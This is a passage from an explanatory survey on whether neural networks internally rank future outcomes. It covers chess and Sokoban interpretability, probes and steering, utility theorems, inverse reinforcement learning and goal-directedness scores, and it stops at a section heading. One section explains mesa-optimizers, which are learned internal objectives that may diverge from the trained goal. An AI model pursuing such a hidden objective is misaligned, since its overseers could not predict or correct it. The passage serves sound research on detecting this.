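# Do Trained Networks Internally Represent Value Orderings over Future Outcomes?

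## What it means for a network to rank future outcomes

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network does well at some task, such as playing chess, solving a maze or continuing a text. Nobody specifies how the network should do the task, so researchers have to find out afterwards what it computes. They would like to know, for example, how a network that chooses well makes its choices. It may hold a ranking of the futures its actions could lead to, and take the action that leads to the best one. Or it may have stored good responses to the kinds of situation it met in training, without holding any ranking of futures.

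An *outcome* is a future state of the world, the game or the task that the network's action could help bring about. A *value ordering* is a ranking of outcomes from worse to better. A ranking with numbers attached also shows how much better one outcome is than another.

### Two players with the same moves

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described two machines that would play perfect chess. One uses a function f(P) that equals +1 if the position P is won, 0 if it is drawn and −1 if it is lost. On its turn, the machine computes f for every position it could move to and plays the move with the highest result. The other machine looks up the current position in a "dictionary" that lists the correct move for every possible position, and plays that move.

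Neither machine is practical. Shannon put the number of chess positions at roughly 10^43, far too many for a dictionary, and estimated that computing f by playing every line out to the end would take more than 10^90 years for the first move alone. But if someone built both and filled the dictionary with the moves of the machine that computes f, the two would make the same move in every position, and no opponent could tell them apart by playing against them. Anyone who looked inside could tell them apart, because the machine that computes f contains a number for each position a move leads to and a step that compares the numbers, while the dictionary machine contains a list of moves.

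So whether a player ranks outcomes depends on how it works internally. Real networks are harder to classify than Shannon's machines, because a network with stored responses has no literal dictionary. It generalizes from the positions in its training to new ones, and it may combine stored responses with some evaluation.

### The vocabulary, on one chess position

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses a small puzzle to explain its work on the chess network Leela. White is to move, and the only winning move is knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving the rook to h4.

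A *policy* is the rule by which a network turns its input into an action, or into a probability for each action. A good policy puts most of its probability on the knight move. The term applies however the action is chosen, so both of Shannon's machines have a policy.

A *value function* gives the expected success from a state onward. In chess, this is usually the chance of winning from a position. In reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, it is the expected total future reward, often with later rewards counting for less. The *action value*, written Q(s, a), is the expected success from taking action a in state s. Given exact action values, the best action is the one with the largest Q(s, a). If Q is the chance of winning, the knight move in the puzzle has a Q of 100%, and every other move has less.

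Good values are hard to obtain, so Shannon proposed a crude substitute that counts a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, with 200 for the king so that checkmate outweighs everything else. After Black's capture in the puzzle, White is down a knight and scores 3 points worse than before. One move later, White has won by 200. Whether the knight move is scored as bad or winning therefore depends on how far ahead the calculation goes.

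*Look-ahead* means using representations of later moves or states to decide the present action. For example, a network looks ahead if it represents the rook's later position on h4 and that representation helps cause it to move its knight now. *Search* is more demanding because it requires forming several candidate plans, evaluating them and selecting one. In a small example from Shannon, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, so nine positions need a score. Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, which makes White's three moves worth +1, −7 and −6. White therefore plays the move worth +1. A player can look ahead along a single line without making such a comparison. Jenner and colleagues state that they tested Leela for look-ahead along one line and did not test whether it compares several.

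An *amortized heuristic* is a learned shortcut from situation to response. It stores the results of earlier optimization and does not score outcomes when choosing. A player who has seen enough positions of this kind may give up the knight because the pattern looks right, without thinking about the rook. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, explains that the name fits because collecting solutions and learning from them takes a lot of work, but that work is spread over many later uses that each take little.

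A network can also learn a value function as a shortcut, outputting "72% for White" directly, just as it might output a move. Although this score is amortized, it can still be part of a value ordering, which requires only that scores for outcomes exist and get compared, however the network produces them.

### A ladder of claims

People who say that a network "plans" or "has goals" can mean claims of very different strength. From weak to strong:

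1. **Prediction.** An observer can predict the future from the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output.
2. **Plan.** The activations represent a course of action, and this representation affects what the network goes on to do.
3. **Scoring.** The activations represent several options, each with a score on one common scale.
4. **Choice.** The scores decide which option the network takes, so that a change in the scores changes the choice to match.

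A network has a value ordering over outcomes only if it scores them, and the ordering affects its behavior only if it uses those scores to choose. An *internal evaluator* is a part of a network that scores outcomes and whose scores influence the network's choices.

Evidence for a weaker claim is often taken as evidence for a stronger one, as research on Sokoban illustrates. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a *plan* as a sequence of future actions. A network *causally represents* a plan if a simple model can extract the plan from the network's internal state and changing that state alters the later actions in the way the simple model predicts. The paper defines *search*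 as a decision process that generates several possible plans, complete or partial, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value.

They found strong evidence that the network represents a plan that affects its actions, and this plan predicts box movements about 50 steps ahead. They did not find search, but had low confidence that it was absent, since the network might score plans by some quantity they had not thought to look for.

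Taufeeque and colleagues found that a linear formula applied to the activations of any one layer recovers the network's own estimate of its future reward almost perfectly, accounting for 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation. This does not show that the network weighs its options by value. Each step in this version of Sokoban deducts 0.1 points, so the number of squares the agent still has to cross almost determines its future reward. A formula that counts the squares on the planned route will therefore predict the value estimate, whether or not the network used a score to pick that route. Taufeeque and colleagues also looked, square by square, for separate values attached to separate plans and saw no such pattern. Without further evidence, the signal belongs on the lowest rung.

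Definitions also differ between research groups. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network of the same design and concluded that it plans. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They accept signs that the agent avoids or improves bad plans as evidence of evaluation. That is a reasonable use of the word, but a network could drop a route on reaching a wall without placing two routes on a common scale. The same network could therefore plan in Bush and colleagues' sense and show no search in Taufeeque and colleagues' sense.

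### Evaluators by design, and predictions that favour nothing

Many game-playing networks contain a value estimate because their designers added a *value head*, an output trained to predict the final result. Leela's value head gives the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and the Sokoban network's value head estimates future reward. In both networks, a separate output, the policy head, produces the move. The two heads share earlier layers, but the policy head does not use the value head's output, so removing the value head after training would not change the network's moves.

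A value head therefore shows that the shared body carries enough information to predict success, which is expected because the designers trained it to do so. The more interesting possibility is an evaluator that nobody specified, which training produced because its scores helped the network choose. When researchers find a value signal in the shared body of a network with a value head, they have to consider that the signal may serve only the value head.

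Predicting success also differs from favouring it. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) provide a clear example in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took positions from ten million human chess games, had the engine Stockfish 16 rate them, and trained networks of one design on three targets. One network predicts the win percentage of a position, another predicts the win percentage of a given move in a position, and the third predicts Stockfish's preferred move.

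The versions that predict percentages only take an input and return a number, so Ruoss and colleagues added a rule outside the network to choose moves. With action values, the rule runs the network on every legal move and picks the move with the highest result. With position values, it picks the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest value. The largest action-value network, combined with its rule, played at grandmaster level against humans in fast online games. Changing "highest" to "lowest" in that rule would make the system play to lose, even though the network's weights would be the same and its predictions just as accurate. Any preference for winning in this system is therefore in the line of code that picks the move.

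The version that predicts the move directly outputs a probability for each move, which ranks the moves but not necessarily the outcomes they lead to. Ruoss and colleagues measure how well this ranking agrees with Stockfish's, but a high probability means that Stockfish would probably play the move, and the network could predict that by recognizing a pattern, without representing the position that follows. An evaluator of outcomes scores the resulting position, regardless of which moves led to it. Nearly every policy network outputs a list of numbers and selects the largest, so counting such lists as value orderings would make the question trivial.

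### Mesa-optimizers

The AI safety literature calls a network at the top of the ladder a *mesa-optimizer* ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimizer* as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The training procedure is itself an optimizer, called the *base optimizer*, because it searches for weights that do well on the training objective. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses in its own search is the *mesa-objective*.

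"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses a bottle cap as its standard example of something that is not an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no search and represents no aim. A human designer did the optimizing. Similarly, a network can be the product of heavy optimization and do none itself. Evan Hubinger, the lead author, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the paper defines optimization "in a very mechanistic way", meaning by the internal process rather than the results.

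The paper distinguishes the mesa-objective from the *behavioural objective*, the objective an ideal observer would infer from behaviour alone. Everything has a behavioural objective, even if it is only to do whatever it does, so finding one reveals little. A mesa-objective exists only if the network uses it, and it can differ from what the designers rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. Training might produce an agent that searches for doors or one that searches for red things, and nobody would see a difference until the agent met a blue door.

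Taken literally, the definition is strict. The paper's example of a mesa-optimizer is the human brain, with evolution as the base optimizer, but it is far from clear that any part of the brain explicitly encodes one objective that the rest maximizes. The paper also leaves open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective. A network could have a partial or local value ordering, use it for some decisions, and still fit the definition poorly. For a long time nobody had a clear example of an agent that fitted it well, but Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) argue in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that a network trained to play Sokoban does.

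### Four tools for looking inside

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from four techniques.

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict some quantity from a network's activations. It is usually linear, which means that for each possible answer it multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds up the results. Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful one might compute the answer from raw information about the board. As a further check, Bush and colleagues trained matching probes on the raw Sokoban board, and Jenner and colleagues trained theirs on a copy of Leela with random weights. The probe predicted the target square of White's move after next with 92% accuracy on the real Leela and 15% on the random copy, so most of its accuracy depended on what Leela had learned. Even a perfect probe, though, would show only that the information is present,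 not that the network uses it.

*Activation patching* tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. Researchers run the network on two slightly different inputs, copy selected activations from one run into the other, and let the computation continue. If the output changes a lot, the copied activations held information that the output depends on. In the knight puzzle, the second input would be the same board with one piece added, removed or shifted so that the knight move no longer works, and the experimenter might copy only the activations for the square h4. The choice of second input matters a great deal. Jenner and colleagues picked changes that had a large effect on Leela's preferred move but little effect on a weaker network's, hoping to detect whatever Leela does beyond shallow pattern matching.

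*Ablation* removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero, and measures what changes. Any damage might hurt performance, so a good ablation has a control. In their 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues sorted the Sokoban network's internal channels into 59 that seemed to carry the plan and 37 that did not. Erasing what the plan channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, against 10.5% for the others. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased a random 37 of the plan channels, which still reduced it by 41.3%. A result like this locates the plan but doesn't show whether anything in those channels is a score.

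*Steering* adds a chosen direction to the activations, to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. The direction often comes from a probe. Write h for the list of activations, p for the probe's weights, and p·h for the probe's reading. To push the reading up to a target α with the smallest possible change, the 2024 Sokoban study replaced h with

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − p·h),

where ‖p‖ is the length of p. If the reading is already at α or above, nothing changes. The size of α takes some tuning, since too small a push does nothing and too large a push makes the agent act at random.

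Steering can reveal differences between probes that both predict well. The 2024 study had one probe for the direction in which each box would move and another for which box the agent would move next. They scored 86.4 and 74.2 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. Steering with the box-direction probe redirected the agent in 82.5% of cases, if any direction that avoided an obvious dead end counts as a success. With the next-box probe, the best success rate was 15.1%. Such a failure could mean that the network ignores the information, or that the probe may have picked up activations that only correlate with the ones the network uses. The 2025 study found that the second explanation was partly right for an earlier probe of the agent's own movements. Steering with that probe had a success rate of 20.7%, while editing the channels for those movements directly raised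 it to 53.2%.

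## Why behaviour alone does not reveal an internal ranking

We can observe a network's choices without access to its activations, which probes and steering require. Economists have long inferred people's preferences from their choices, and the same method partly works on networks. If a network's choices are consistent, they fit a ranking of outcomes, often with a precise number assigned to each outcome. But many different rankings can fit the same choices, and the network may not represent any of them internally.

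### What the representation theorems prove

A *representation theorem* states that any agent whose choices meet certain conditions behaves as if it maximized some quantity. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known one in the 1940s, for choices between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. The agent must be able to compare any two lotteries, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C. If it ranks B between A and C, it must find some mixture of A and C exactly as good as B. Mixing the same third lottery into two options in the same proportion must not change which one it prefers.

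Any such agent has a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. Suppose an agent ranks A above B above C, and is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. If we set the utility of A to 1 and of C to 0, the utility of B must be 0.7. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage dropped the assumption that the probabilities are known. From choices that satisfy his axioms, an observer can derive both a utility function and the agent's beliefs about how likely events are.

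Neither theorem shows that the agent contains a utility function. In the example, the agent only made choices, from which the observer calculated the 0.7. Similarly, the moves of Shannon's dictionary machine fit the function f perfectly, although the machine never computes f. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) note in *General agents contain world models* that an observer may be able to assign a utility function and beliefs even to an agent that picks every action at random, although random choice requires neither. They add that Savage's theorem needs a preference order over all actions, while a policy shows only the most preferred one, and that most current systems violate the theorem's axioms. Likewise, when researchers fit a utility function to a language model's choices, the fit does not show that the model contains one.

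### Action values for free

If a network outputs a probability for every action, we can learn more from its output than which action is most probable. Under one popular model of behaviour, these probabilities can be converted directly into action values.

Suppose an agent maximizes its expected reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The bonus is τ times the *entropy* of its action probabilities, a measure of how evenly they spread over the actions, and τ is the *temperature*. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give the resulting policy in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. In the notation used here, it is

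π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/τ).

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, the sum runs over all available actions a′, and Q counts future bonuses along with future rewards. Such a policy is *soft-optimal*: better actions get more probability, but the best does not get all of it. Now define the value of the state as V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/τ). The denominator then equals exp(V(s)/τ), and taking logarithms on both sides gives

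log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / τ.

V(s) cancels when we compare two actions in the same state. If an agent goes left with probability 0.73 and right with probability 0.27, the log probabilities are −0.31 and −1.31, so at τ = 1 going left is worth about 1 more than going right. But we can't infer the temperature τ from these probabilities, and at τ = 2 the same probabilities would imply a gap of about 2.

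Every policy that gives each action some probability fits the formula in which an action's probability is proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's value and τ is a temperature. A good fit is therefore not evidence that a network represents values internally. A network's policy head typically outputs raw scores called *logits*, and a final step exponentiates them and scales the results to add up to 1, which is the same formula with logits in place of Q/τ. Anyone can multiply the logits by τ, add a constant for each state and call the results action values. Skalse and Abate (2022) point out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that every such set of action values also corresponds to some reward function.

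Let V(s) be any number for each state s, and let Q(s,a) = V(s) + τ log π(a|s). Let the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a be Q(s,a) − γV(s′), where γ is the *discount*, the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. The policy π is then soft-optimal for this reward, and V is its value function.

Any policy therefore determines a ranking of the actions within each state, but not a ranking of the states themselves, because the numbers V(s) were arbitrary. In chess, a player might choose evenly between two equally good moves in a won position, and evenly between two equally bad moves in a lost one. Each move has probability 0.5 in both positions, so the probabilities do not show that the first position is better.

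### Many rewards, one policy

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The freedom to choose V(s) makes this hard. Lowering V(s) by some amount Φ(s) in each state, while keeping the policy fixed, changes the reward to

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Researchers call this *potential-based shaping* and call Φ the potential. Along any path, after discounting, the amount subtracted for leaving a state cancels the amount added one step earlier for entering it. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, which is the same for every plan, so the best plan stays the best.

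Suppose an agent walks from a hall through a kitchen into a garden, where the task ends. Its only reward is 10 for entering the garden, and the discount factor is 0.9. We then reshape the reward with a potential of 100 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere.

| | Original reward | Reshaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Step from hall to kitchen | 0 | 90 |
| Each step of waiting in the kitchen | 0 | −10 |
| Step from kitchen to garden | 10 | −90 |
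| Total from the hall, walking straight to the garden | 9 | 9 |
| Total from the hall, waiting in the kitchen forever | 0 | 0 |
| Value of being in the hall | 9 | 9 |
| Value of being in the kitchen | 10 | −90 |

Both rewards make it best to walk straight to the garden, so an observer sees the same behaviour. But being in the kitchen is better than being in the hall under the original reward and far worse under the reshaped one.

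Shaping is one of several sources of ambiguity. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given environment exactly when they differ by some combination of shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between an action's possible results without changing the action's average reward. Skalse and colleagues stress that more data from the same source cannot remove such an ambiguity, but that it is often harmless, because someone who only wants a good policy for the same environment can use any reward function that fits the data.

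The ambiguity matters when circumstances change. If the discount in the example falls to 0.5, an agent maximising the original reward still walks to the garden, for a total of 5. Under the reshaped reward, walking to the garden yields 45 and waiting in the kitchen forever yields 80, so the agent never leaves the kitchen. Skalse and Abate show that this problem is general under the standard models of behaviour, where a reward that fits the behaviour in one environment may lead to the wrong policy once the discount or the effects of actions change.

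Inverse reinforcement learning also needs an assumption about how rewards produce behaviour, and the assumption may be wrong. Skalse and Abate find that if the method assumes a perfectly optimal agent, any deviation from that assumption can make the inferred reward wrong. If the method instead assumes that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, the inferred reward still has the right optimal policies as long as the real agent gives its best actions the highest probability. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured how large the errors can be and concluded that a very mild mistake in the assumption can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

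### When the goal is known and the choice is not

An observer who knows an agent's exact goal may still be unable to predict what it will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* with an imaginary medical AI that chooses between two treatments to maximize recoveries. The AI has learned precisely how often each treatment works and how recovery is correlated with blood pressure. In the training population, treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and treatment 0 cures 40%, so the AI picks treatment 1.

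Then some patients start taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues describe two causal models that the AI might have internally, which agree on everything observable in training. For the new patients, the first model predicts recovery rates of 80% with treatment 1 and 20% with treatment 0, while the second predicts 40% and 80%. An AI with the first model keeps choosing treatment 1 and an AI with the second switches to treatment 0, although both have the same goal and have behaved identically so far.

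Behaviour does narrow the possibilities. It limits the AI's estimate of the advantage of treatment 1 to between −0.4 and +0.8, instead of −1 to +1. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when past behaviour rules out a decision. The condition is easier to meet if the new circumstances were already common in training. Watching the AI in several environments also helps. But if the AI knows only that something has changed, and not how, past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision.

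The example assumes that the observer knows the AI's utility. Training might instead have instilled a proxy, an internal notion of health that only correlates with real recovery. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to recovery, the AI's behaviour places no limits on its preferences in the new situation. If the observer knows that the proxy counts at least 90% of real recoveries as successes, the limits are only a little wider than in the example, at −0.64 and +0.82. The observer therefore needs some outside information about the internal ranking to infer much about it from behaviour.

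### Scores for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how strongly a system's behaviour suggests a goal, without claiming to find that goal inside the system. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict it.

Their measure starts from a candidate utility function. For each level of success an agent could reach, it takes the most random policy that reaches that level. In standard decision problems, these are the soft-optimal policies at different temperatures. The score is the average log probability that the best-fitting of these policies gives to the agent's actual choices, minus the average log probability that random guessing gives them.

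In one example, a mouse finds cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy predicts its moves with an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin flip, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the same utility function with its sign reversed predicts its behaviour perfectly.

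A goal-directedness score depends heavily on which variables the utility function may refer to. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so it is pointless to score a language model on the text it writes. The soft-optimal identity leads to the same conclusion, because if each complete text gets a reward equal to τ times the log probability that the model writes it, then without discounting the model is exactly soft-optimal for that reward, whatever it writes. A useful test has to limit the candidate goals to something outside the actions, such as the later state of a maze. Even then, the score measures how strongly the behaviour suggests a goal. In a small grid world, the score fell when the experimenters enlarged the target area, since reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

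A low score can also reflect incompetence. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare an agent with what it could achieve if it fully used its own abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

An agent scores 0.5 if it builds a 16.5 cm tower when random stacking would give 15 cm and full use of its abilities would give 18 cm. Everitt and colleagues estimated these abilities by testing each subtask separately. They gave language models from 2024 and early 2025 noisy measurements of up to five blocks and asked them to build towers. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then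 built a poor tower. Most models fell short of a full score on some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest.

A shortfall could mean that the goal had little influence, or that another goal competed with it. Everitt and colleagues raise the second possibility, since developers may have trained the models to keep answers short, and the score covers only the goal in the prompt. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) probes an agent's activations for its beliefs about the environment and its multi-step plans, and compares these with what it does. This can distinguish a sensible choice based on a false belief from a poor choice based on a true one, but it does not show whether the agent gave its options scores.

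### Direct and amortized optimization

Behaviour alone does not reveal which of two kinds of optimizer a network is. Beren Millidge describes both in Conjecture's post on amortized optimization. A *direct optimizer* works out its response afresh for each situation, as a chess program does when it searches through possible moves. An *amortized optimizer* relies on learned shortcuts instead.

A direct optimizer and an amortized optimizer can act the same way in every familiar situation and still respond differently to more computing power. With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the best solution to the problem it is given. An amortized optimizer only approaches the best possible summary of its training data, which may not contain that solution. On unfamiliar problems, its performance depends on how well its shortcuts generalize.

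One could object that the distinction between direct and amortized optimization is a matter of degree. A language model that always outputs its most probable next word is also picking a maximum. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, plans by tree search, but it learned its model of the game, its position values and its first guesses at good moves. A network could also learn a search procedure from data, in which case amortized training would produce a direct optimizer. Millidge accepts much of this and expects advanced systems to combine both kinds of optimization, as people do when they act on habit in familiar situations and plan in new ones.

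But a hybrid still has parts that do different jobs. In the Go program AlphaGo, one network suggests moves, another estimates who will win, and a search procedure uses both. An engineer can replace the network that estimates who will win and leave the rest alone. It is therefore more useful to ask which parts such a system has and how much each contributes to a choice. This reply works best for systems that people assembled from parts. Training could spread evaluation and stored responses over the same weights, which may make the parts much harder to separate, but the question would still make sense.

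Millidge also gives a reason to doubt that search happens inside a single pass through a network. A pass has a fixed number of steps, but search usually needs many repetitions and branches. A language model can get around this limit by writing intermediate results and reading them back, and a recurrent network, like those that play Sokoban, can carry information from one time step to the next.

### A model of the world without a ranking

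Behaviour does reveal some of what an agent must have learned. Richens and colleagues prove that a sufficiently general agent contains a model of its world, and they show how to extract that model from the agent's choices alone.

Their theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules. The agent can observe every state and can reach any state from any other. It receives a goal as part of its input and picks its actions without randomness. A goal can be a sequence, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between sequences. A goal's *depth* is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible, so δ measures how far the agent may fall short.

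Let P be the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. From the agent's choices, one can compute an estimate of P whose error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of depth 50 and 0.02 for depth 1,000.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a lever opens a door 30% of the time. The agent must pull it ten times and can succeed in either of two ways: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The agent's first action commits it to one of the two. With r = 2, "more than 2" has a 62% chance, so a good agent chooses that. With r = 3, "at most 3" has a 65% chance, so the agent switches. From the switch between 2 and 3 out of 10, an observer can infer that the door opens about 30% of the time. Repeating this for every action and state recovers the whole model. A less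 competent agent may switch at a slightly different point, which makes the estimate less precise.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered an accurate model on average, even though the agent failed completely at some goals. Longer goals are essential, however. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next state while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and to environments that agents can see only in part. For agents that choose at random, the estimate is less precise and δ must be below one half.

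A model of this kind gives the probability of each next state but does not indicate which states are good. The agent receives its goal as an input, and the theorem requires it to be as competent at reaching a state as at avoiding it. Richens and colleagues describe a triangle of policy, goal and world model, in which any two help to determine the third. Planning derives the policy from the other two, and inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal. Their method derives the world model from the policy and the goal, which the experimenter already knows because they set it.

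The theorem also doesn't show how the agent uses its model, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. It concerns only the policy, so it would also hold for an enormous version of Shannon's dictionary with an entry for every goal and every history. In the lever bets, such a dictionary could behave as if it scored the two options by their chances of success, and an observer could recover the lever's 30% from its entries, even though it never compares anything.

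## Tests that separate an internal evaluator from stored heuristics

Researchers who can read and change a network's activations do not have to rely on its choices alone. Suppose they find a signal that seems to give the value of an outcome. Five tests help to show whether it belongs to an evaluator:

1. The signal predicts success better than a probe that has only the input.
2. It puts different kinds of option on one scale.
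3. It changes when an outcome's worth changes.
4. It covers options that the network does not choose.
5. Editing it changes the choice in the predicted direction.

No single test settles the matter, because stored heuristics can pass some of them and an evaluator can fail some.

### A corridor with two exits

A corridor has five cells, with exit A next to cell 1 and exit B next to cell 5. Leaving by A is worth 1.0 and leaving by B is worth 0.6, and each step multiplies that value by 0.9. Cell i is i steps from A and 6 − i steps from B, so walking from it to A scores 1.0 × 0.9^i and walking to B scores 0.6 × 0.9^(6−i). The table shows these scores and the scores after A's value falls to 0.5.

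| Cell | Score of B | Score of A at 1.0 | Better exit | Score of A at 0.5 | Better exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.354 | 0.900 | A | 0.450 | A |
| 2 | 0.394 | 0.810 | A | 0.405 | A |
| 3 | 0.437 | 0.729 | A | 0.365 | B |
| 4 | 0.486 | 0.656 | A | 0.328 | B |
| 5 | 0.540 | 0.590 | A | 0.295 | B |

At first, every cell should head for A. After the fall, cells 3, 4 and 5 should turn to B.

Suppose a network chooses between exit A and one other exit from each of five cells, and it chooses A every time. Lowering A's worth from 1.0 to 0.5 makes the other exit the better choice from cells 3, 4 and 5. An evaluator stores the worth of each exit, computes both scores and takes the larger, so changing its one stored number for A changes all three choices at once. A stored policy contains only the choice for each cell and no number for A's worth, so someone has to retrain cells 3, 4 and 5 one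 by one.

An agent could also store the finished scores and compare them when choosing, but a change in A's worth would leave them unchanged. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, call these *cached values*. They are easy to use but are no longer tied to particular outcomes. An agent that learns cached values usually updates each state from the stored value of the next one. The change in A's worth would therefore affect cell 1 first, where the agent's choice should stay the same, and only later reach the cells where its choice should change.

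### Comparing the signal with the input

The first test needs a baseline, such as a probe on the raw board or on a network with random weights. For language models, researchers can train the baseline probe on the output of a separate text encoder. If the baseline predicts success as well as the signal from the trained network does, that signal is not evidence that the network learned to evaluate anything.

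This comparison can fail to detect an evaluator. If a network for the corridor has five inputs, one per cell, a linear probe on those inputs can give each cell its own weight and predict every value perfectly. No network could do better, even one that computes the whole table, so the test needs more situations than a probe can memorize.

A signal can also beat the baseline without being a value. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, describe how this could happen in brain recordings. Many experiments use only a few options, and a neuron may respond to which option is present, regardless of how good it is. Three options can be ranked by response strength in six ways. One matches the order of value and one reverses it, so if the orders were random, a third of these neurons would seem to track value. A network's learned categories could be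 mistaken for values in the same way.

### Different kinds of option on one scale

Testing with different kinds of options helps rule out such identity codes. An evaluator must be able to compare options such as a small gain nearby and a large one far away, so it has to score both on the same scale. A probe trained on one kind of option should therefore work on another without retraining.

Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test in monkeys. If neurons encode value in units that add up, an offer of two 0.05 ml portions of juice should produce roughly the same activity as an offer of one 0.10 ml portion, even when the monkey has never seen that combination. They knew of no experiment that had tried this.

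A signal for attention could also pass the test, because good offers of any kind attract attention and speed up responses. An agent can also compare unlike options without a common scale. For example, someone looking for an apartment may compare rents and consider size only if the rents are close. Hayden and Niv cite a rule of this type, the *priority heuristic*, which accounts for many patterns in people's choices between gambles without computing the value of any gamble.

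### Changing what an outcome is worth

An evaluator should respond at once when an outcome's worth changes, but this tests for one only if the change is new to the network. A network trained in thousands of corridors with different exits could have stored a response for each combination, and might rely on memory to head towards B from cells 3, 4 and 5.

Some stored knowledge is more flexible than a policy but less flexible than an evaluator. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) discusses agents that store how often they expect to visit each state in the future, with later visits counting for less. Let M(s,s′) be the expected visits to s′ from s, and r(s′) the worth of s′. The value of s is then

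V(s) = Σ M(s,s′) r(s′).

*Reward Bases* (2024) points out that an agent that has stored M can recompute every value as soon as r changes, without simulating any steps. But M depends on the agent's old behaviour. Suppose an agent in the corridor knows where each step leads and has always walked to A. After A's worth falls to 0.5, the agent turns to B only in cell 5, which is one step from B. From cell 4, a step towards B leads to cell 5, and M still predicts that the agent will walk back from there to A. That route takes six steps and scores 0.5 × 0.9^6 = 0.266, while walking straight to A scores 0.328. The edit therefore changes the agent's move in one cell instead of three.

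Changing the route to a reward exposes an agent's reliance on stored visits more clearly than changing the reward does. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) describes an experiment that tested both changes. People saw two sequences of three images, each followed by a different reward. They then saw the sequences again from the second image onwards, with either the rewards or the third images swapped, and chose between the two first images. An agent that relies on stored visits can adjust its choice when the rewards are swapped, but when the images are swapped, its stored visits (M) are wrong until it relearns them.

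### Outcome devaluation in animals

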